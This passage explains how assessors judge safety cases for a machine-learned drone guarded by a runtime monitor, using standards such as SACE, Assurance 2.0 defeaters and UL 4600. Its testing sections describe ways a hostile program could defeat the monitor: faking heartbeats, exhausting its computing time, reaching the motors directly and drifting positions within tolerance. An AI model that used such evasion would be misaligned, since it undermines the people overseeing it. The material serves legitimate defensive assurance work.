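The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, which *GURU* describes as still in development, could supply the missing process for the model itself. In his 2023 presentation, Cofer outlined the draft, then called AS6983, in four steps:

1. Developers define the operating conditions, collect data that represents them and train the model.
2. They show that the trained model has no unintended behaviour. It must handle new inputs between the training examples, give stable answers when an input changes slightly, and cope with inputs near the edge of its operating conditions.
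3. They turn the model into aircraft software by conventional methods.
4. They verify that the software on the aircraft's hardware keeps the properties of the trained model.

All four steps produce evidence about the model. Cofer lists runtime assurance separately, as one of several tools that could help make machine learning trustworthy.

He expected small networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could qualify up to level A. Networks that process images could not yet meet the objectives, because they were too large and their requirements too hard to write down. For level D functions, where a failure has only minor effects, he suggested that developers could treat the network as a black box and test whether it meets its requirements.

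Whether a camera-based system can qualify therefore depends on the level its guarded model must reach. If Fenn and colleagues are right that a model behind a level A monitor still needs level C, an image-processing network could not yet qualify for such a function, however good its monitor was. Developers could use existing methods if authorities accepted level D behind a sufficiently independent monitor.

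## What an assessor should ask to see

Aviation authorities have not settled how much a monitor can reduce the evidence a model needs, so the assessor of an envelope argument has to judge much of it on its merits. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes assessors as reviewing the developers' argument that the system is safe without repeating their work. Assessors may also commission independent analyses that change the argument.

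For the drone's boundary, the assessor can go through the five original claims and the later claim that interventions injure nobody.

| Claim | Question to ask | Evidence that answers it | Evidence that looks relevant but does not answer it | Finding that should stop approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limits are the right ones | What covers each hazard on the list, and who looked for missing ones? | Hazard analysis by people who know the site, and a fresh survey of the line | The network's accuracy on test images | A known hazard has no limit and no other control |
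| Staying within the limits prevents the harm | Could the drone hurt someone on the road without crossing the line? | Trials of where a drone without power lands in the strongest permitted wind | The network's accuracy in following planned routes | A drone that loses power at the line can reach the road |
| The monitor acts in time | What are the longest delay and the largest position error? | Worst-case timing analysis, and comparison with independent tracking | The network's accuracy in locating the boundary, or the monitor's average delay | A measured delay or error exceeds the figure in the calculation |
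| The fallback works | Does it work from the hardest state in which the monitor can engage it? | Braking trials at top speed with the weakest battery and strongest tailwind | Braking trials in calm air | Any stop is weaker than the calculation assumes |
| The model cannot defeat any of this | What can the network's software reach besides the gate? | Inspection of wiring and memory, and tests with a hostile program | The network's accuracy, or a long record without interference | A signal from the network can relax, delay or silence the monitor |
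| Interventions injure nobody | How often does the monitor act, and who is nearby when it does? | Intervention rates for each kind of weather, and checks of the landing areas | The monitor's detection rate | False alarms cluster where a sudden stop is dangerous |

The assessor does not need accuracy scores for the envelope claims, because those claims have to hold however accurate the network is. A score of 99.5 per cent, for example, does not show whether the drone can stop in a tailwind. The assessor does need accuracy figures for the person-detecting network, broken down by light, weather and clothing, because the case relies on that network to protect roofers.

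### Weighing the evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby separate a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful", and want developers to justify the step between them. Their example is from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines. Aircraft with heavy engine damage had not come back to be counted, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes, even though the counts seemed to favour the fuselage. The drone's log of interventions is incomplete in a similar way, because it leaves out every approach that the monitor missed.

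An assessor can also ask how much a piece of evidence discriminates between a true claim and a false one. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, from the statistician I. J. Good, is

weight of evidence = log( P(E | C) / P(E | not C) )

where E is the evidence and C is the claim. Suppose C is that the drone brakes at 5 m/s² or more in all permitted conditions. Forty good stops in calm air are very likely if C is true, but they are almost as likely if the brakes fall short only in a tailwind. The ratio is close to 1 and the weight close to zero. Now suppose that a series of tailwind trials would succeed with probability 0.98 if C is true and 0.05 if it is false. The ratio is about 20, which gives a weight of 1.3 in base-10 logarithms. The probabilities are judgements, but the assessor can see which trials to ask for without agreeing on their exact values.

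Forty more stops in calm air would add very little, since everyone would expect them to succeed too. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advise looking for a different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of motor power alongside the braking trials.

### Attacking the argument with defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, a 2024 paper, distinguishes three kinds according to what they attack. For the claim that the monitor brakes the drone before the line, they could be:

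- Rebutting (the claim is false): with a cold battery, the drone brakes too weakly and crosses.
- Undermining (the evidence is unreliable): the sensor that measured braking in the trials reads too high.
- Undercutting (the conclusion does not follow): the trials were accurate, but the drone carried a lighter camera than it does on inspections.

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging safety cases, makes defeaters part of the record. A reviewer who doubts a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning attaches the doubt to it. From then on the affected claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that relies on it, up to the top claim. The case cannot close until the developers have dealt with the doubt in one of three ways:

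1. They refute it, with an argument and evidence of their own.
2. They find that it is right and change the case, and the system too if necessary.
3. They accept it as a residual doubt because the risk is small enough.

If a defeater turns out to be right, the claim is unsupported but not necessarily false. For example, if the braking sensor reads too high, the brakes may still be good enough, but nobody has shown that they are. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) mentions that developers can sometimes fix a flaw in the system by adding a runtime monitor. It also recommends keeping refuted defeaters in the file, which can save later reviewers from repeating the same investigation.

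Developers could use residual doubts to excuse problems they should deal with, so Bloomfield and Rushby limit them. A doubt whose risk exceeds the threshold for concern can never be residual. Smaller doubts can add up, so the developers have to count them. For example, if an automatic code checker leaves some warnings for people to judge by eye, ten might be acceptable, but not 100.

These rules cover only the defeaters that somebody raises. *CoDefeater* (2024) investigates whether language models can help reviewers find more, using a small drone's battery as one example. New defeaters also appear after approval. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends a set process for investigating them quickly, starting with the most significant.

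A long list of defeaters can also mislead. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) warns of "defeater hacking", in which developers choose which defeaters to include so that the case looks robust. As a partial remedy, it proposes a standard card for each defeater that records who raised it, why it matters, where and when it applies, how the developers responded and what risk remains.

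In one example, a drone detects other aircraft by combining radar, a camera and position broadcasts. The safety case relied on the assumption that several sensors would make detection more reliable. But when the sensors disagreed, the drone switched between avoiding an aircraft and ignoring it, and in two of eight test flights it manoeuvred late. The remedy listed on the card is to turn the camera away from the sun. According to the card, some airframes cannot do this, and the defeater remains open.

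This card is informative, but an assessor could still send it back. Keeping the camera out of the sun does not address radar clutter or badly calibrated sensors, which Gohar and colleagues also name as causes. Delays of "more than 1.5 seconds" are also listed as breaches of a 2-second limit, but some of them may be under 2 seconds, so the assessor would need the actual times.

### The structure to expect

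The 2021 templates by Bloomfield and colleagues, produced at the safety consultancy Adelard, include one for a learned sensor with a safety monitor. Its top claim is that the combination has the required safety property, and three claims support it:

1. The sensor performs as well as the case needs.
2. The guards detect when the system is about to leave its permitted region.
3. The recovery actions bring it back.

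A further "side claim" explains why these three are enough. Bloomfield and colleagues consider the structure unremarkable and think the substance of the argument lies in this explanation. An assessor would do well to read it first, because it should show why one fault cannot defeat both the sensor and the guards.

The template divides the guards into three types. An environment guard checks the surroundings. For example, a light sensor can ground a drone in the dark. A health guard checks for signs of trouble inside the model, and a behaviour guard checks inputs and outputs against fixed bounds. For the drone's boundary, the argument has to depend on the behaviour guard. An environment guard can enforce the wind limit, and a health guard is optional. The template's claim about the sensor suits the person-detecting network, but a boundary case that made such a claim about the flying network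 would be relying on that network.

Bloomfield and colleagues held workshops to collect defeaters for this template, and an assessor could start from their list. It includes guards that react too slowly, guards that intervene too readily and cause harm elsewhere, a GPS signal that the sensor and the guard share, and tests that miss part of the permitted region. The suggested remedies include gathering more evidence, simplifying the guard and claiming less.

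*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) considers more of the system's surroundings. Version 1.1 of this University of York guidance appeared in July 2026. It splits the top claim in two, so developers must show that the system is safe both inside and outside its defined operating conditions. The drone's case covers daylight and winds of up to 10 m/s. Under SACE, the operator would also have to show that the drone detects a stronger wind and then takes the least risky action.

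Hawkins and colleagues want assessors to check whether the system recognises the edge of its operating conditions too early, too late or wrongly, and whether it keeps using an old judgement for too long. They suggest leaving a margin, so a drone that can safely fly in winds below 15 km/h, with gusts of up to 20 km/h, might use a single limit of 12 km/h. They also describe a drone that severe weather has blown out to sea, where an emergency landing may be the wrong response. The inspection drone would have the same problem if a gust carried it over the road.

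SACE is too permissive about runtime monitors for an envelope argument. It recommends that the monitor be independent of the components it watches but allows it to "take the same inputs", so one false input can cause errors in both. The guidance assumes that developers look for common causes of failure throughout the project, and an assessor should insist on seeing that analysis wherever the monitor and the network share a sensor. Hawkins and colleagues also require an independent design review, which another organisation may have to carry out for high-risk systems.

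*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), also from York, is broader still. BIG stands for Balanced, Integrated and Grounded. The argument applies to both narrow and general-purpose AI and covers the whole system. According to the University of York's announcement (2025), that includes the system's social side as well as its technical side. In such a case, the drone's boundary argument would be one branch, and others would cover the site manager who closes the roofs, the engineer who still inspects them and the drivers who see a drone beside the fence. Habli and colleagues also stress in their abstract that a case should be proportionate to the risk, so a small drone over a closed site should need a much shorter case than an airliner.

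When checking the case, an assessor can use the Adelard template for the monitor's part, SACE for the drone and its operating conditions, and BIG to look for people or organisations that safety depends on but the case has left out.

### A short review of the drone

Suppose an operator submits a case for the drone with these three claims. (The case and its figures are illustrative.)

1. The monitor engages the fallback whenever the network reports that its own health is below 70 per cent.
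2. The drone brakes at 5 m/s² or more, as 40 trials in calm air showed.
3. The monitor knows the drone's position to within 2 metres. It uses the network's own position estimate, which was that accurate on 99.5 per cent of test images.

The health report fails because a network can steer toward the road while reporting perfect health. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that a confidence value computed as part of a model's prediction is different enough from the model to serve as a monitor by itself. They add that such a value is not a probability, and that developers have to recalibrate its threshold after any change to the model. The operator could therefore no longer retrain the network freely.

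The braking trials may be accurate, but the case permits winds of up to 10 m/s. The assessor asks for new trials with that wind behind the drone, the weakest permitted battery and the heaviest camera. In the weakest stop, the drone decelerates at only 4.2 m/s², so the claim is false.

The position claim has two faults. At ten readings a second, an error rate of 0.5 per cent amounts to 180 bad readings an hour. The test images also don't establish how wrong the network's worst estimate could be. If the network estimated that the drone was 12 metres farther from the line than it really was, the monitor would act so late that the drone could stop 10 metres beyond the line, even with brakes as good as the operator claimed.

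The operator presents this as a case that gives the network no credit. In fact it relies on the network both to notice its own failures and to locate the drone, and a single fault could defeat both. The assessor rejects the case, and the operator returns with these claims:

1. The monitor compares the drone's distance and speed with the switching formula ten times a second and uses nothing from the network. If a reading is missing or late, the fallback takes over.
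2. The drone brakes at 4 m/s² or more in every permitted combination of wind, battery charge and load.
3. The monitor reads a satellite receiver and a set of radio beacons on the site, through connections that the network cannot reach. The position error stays below 2 metres wherever the monitor lets the drone fly. If the two sources disagree or one stops, the drone lands.

The weaker braking figure raises the switching distance at full speed from 29.4 to 35.5 metres. At 5 m/s it rises only from 6.2 to 7.0 metres, so the drone can still photograph most of the roofs near the fence if it flies slowly.

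The repair also creates a new defeater, because a drone that loses both position sources beside the line could drift towards the road while it lands. If the descent takes 5 seconds and the drone can drift at up to 1 m/s, it could move up to 5 metres. The assessor should keep the case open until the operator shows that the gap between the line and the fence is wider than that.

### Trying to make the drone fail

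Testers should try to break the repaired claims by injecting faults, which means causing failures on purpose. In the simplest test, a script replaces the network's commands with the worst ones. It accelerates the drone towards the line from many positions, speeds and angles, times some commands to arrive just after a check, sends impossible values, and floods the gate with commands. Testers should check whether the drone crosses the line and measure how far from it the drone stops. The switching distance includes 2 metres for position error, so after correcting for the actual error, every stop should leave at least 2 metres. A stop that leaves half a metre would pass a simple boundary test, but it shows that the braking, the delay or some other figure is worse than the calculation assumes.

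Testers can go further by replacing the network with a hostile stand-in, a program that acts out the worst case from the thought experiment. It has the same access to memory, processor and wiring as the network. It tries to reach the motors directly, use up the monitor's computing time, fake a heartbeat signal, drain the battery and surge forward whenever it regains control. The program should be written by someone who knows the design but did not build the monitor. Testers could also train a second network on the task and reward it for every metre it travels beyond the line, since it may find a sequence of actions that no person would think of.

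Sensor tests should include subtler faults as well as an unplugged receiver. The prompts Hawkins and colleagues suggest for hazard analysis, including "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible", work equally well for choosing these faults. Testers can freeze a reading, delay it or make it come and go. They should also vary the time between two faults, since the timing of two false spikes set off the Learmonth dive. Slow errors deserve particular attention because they can stay within a monitor's tolerance. For example, if the monitor compares changes in position with the measured speed and tolerates a mismatch of 0.2 m/s, a false position that drifts at that rate passes every check but is 12 metres out after one minute. The radio beacons should expose the error long before then.

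Finally, testers engage the fallback at the edge of the recoverable set, with the drone turning at top speed on the weakest battery in the strongest tailwind. They can do this safely by setting the line across the middle of an empty field. If 300 stops in a row succeed and the trials are independent, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one stop in 100 fails under those conditions.

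The tests need different settings. In simulation, testers can repeat millions of dangerous approaches cheaply, but Bloomfield and colleagues warn that computer-generated input may be unrealistic. Running the real processors against simulated surroundings reveals faults in timing and memory, but only outdoor flights show how wind and cold affect the brakes. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, want developers to justify their confidence in the simulator and any changes they make to the system so that it runs there. For example, if engineers switched off the receiver's consistency check to suit the simulator, the results would be weak evidence about the drone that flies.

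SACE requires a log of every verification activity, including who did what and when, what problems arose, and how people fixed them. The assessor should read the failures first. If the log has none, the testers probably did not try hard enough or did not write everything down.

### What has to continue after approval

SACE covers only the work before a system enters service. UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products such as driverless cars, also covers the time in service and requires safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. Crossing the threshold casts doubt on the claim, even if nobody has been harmed. The number of roofs photographed per day is not a safety performance indicator, because no safety claim depends on it.

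For the drone, the indicators might look like this:

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Braking of at least 4 m/s² | Braking in a short test after each take-off | Investigate below 4.5 m/s²; land below 4 |
| Total delay of at most 0.2 s | Longest time from reading to braking | Investigate above 0.15 s; ground the fleet above 0.2 |
| Position error below 2 m | Difference between the receiver and the beacons | Investigate above 1 m |
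| Nobody is below the flight path | People whom staff find there during a flight | Investigate every case |
| Interventions stay rare | False alarms across the fleet | Investigate above 16 a week, or after a sudden fall |

Most of these thresholds lie well inside the limits, so the operator has time to act before a claim becomes false. Hawkins and colleagues recommend watching trends for the same reason. If braking falls from 5.2 to 4.7 m/s² over a winter, it has crossed no threshold, but the batteries may be wearing out.

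The operator should keep the full data from every intervention and every near miss. A near miss could be a stop that leaves less than the expected 2 metres, a check the monitor skipped, or a flight in which someone switched the monitor off. Each one is a possible defeater, and the assessor should be able to see how the operator answered it.

Service also produces evidence about the learned components. Herd and colleagues describe running a component in shadow mode or inside a safety envelope, where its mistakes do no harm and each output becomes a "safe probe" of its performance. For each situation, they also calculate how uncertain the estimate still is:

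uncertainty = W / (n + W)

Here n is the number of observations in that situation and W is usually the number of possible outcomes. With two outcomes, detecting a roofer or missing one, 1,998 observations in clear weather leave an uncertainty of 0.001. Eight observations in fog leave an uncertainty of 0.2, however well the network did on them. The operator could keep the drone grounded in fog until that figure falls. The formula measures only how much data there is, so someone still has to confirm that each record is correct.

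Some changes should reopen the case before the next flight. Retraining the flying network does not, as long as its connections stay the same, but the operator must measure the intervention rate again. The following do:

- a change to the monitor's code, its limits or the fallback
- a new battery, motor, camera or receiver
- a new building or crane, or a fence in a new place
- a second drone on the site, or flights at dusk
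- retraining the person-detecting network
- using the network's reports to postpone a roof inspection
- a defeater that the operator can neither refute nor accept as a small residual doubt.

The 2020 report by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues also recommends reviewing the security part of the hazard analysis periodically and whenever new information about threats appears. The approval should name the person who decides whether a change reopens the case. That person needs the authority to ground the fleet and preferably should not be responsible for delivering the photographs on time.
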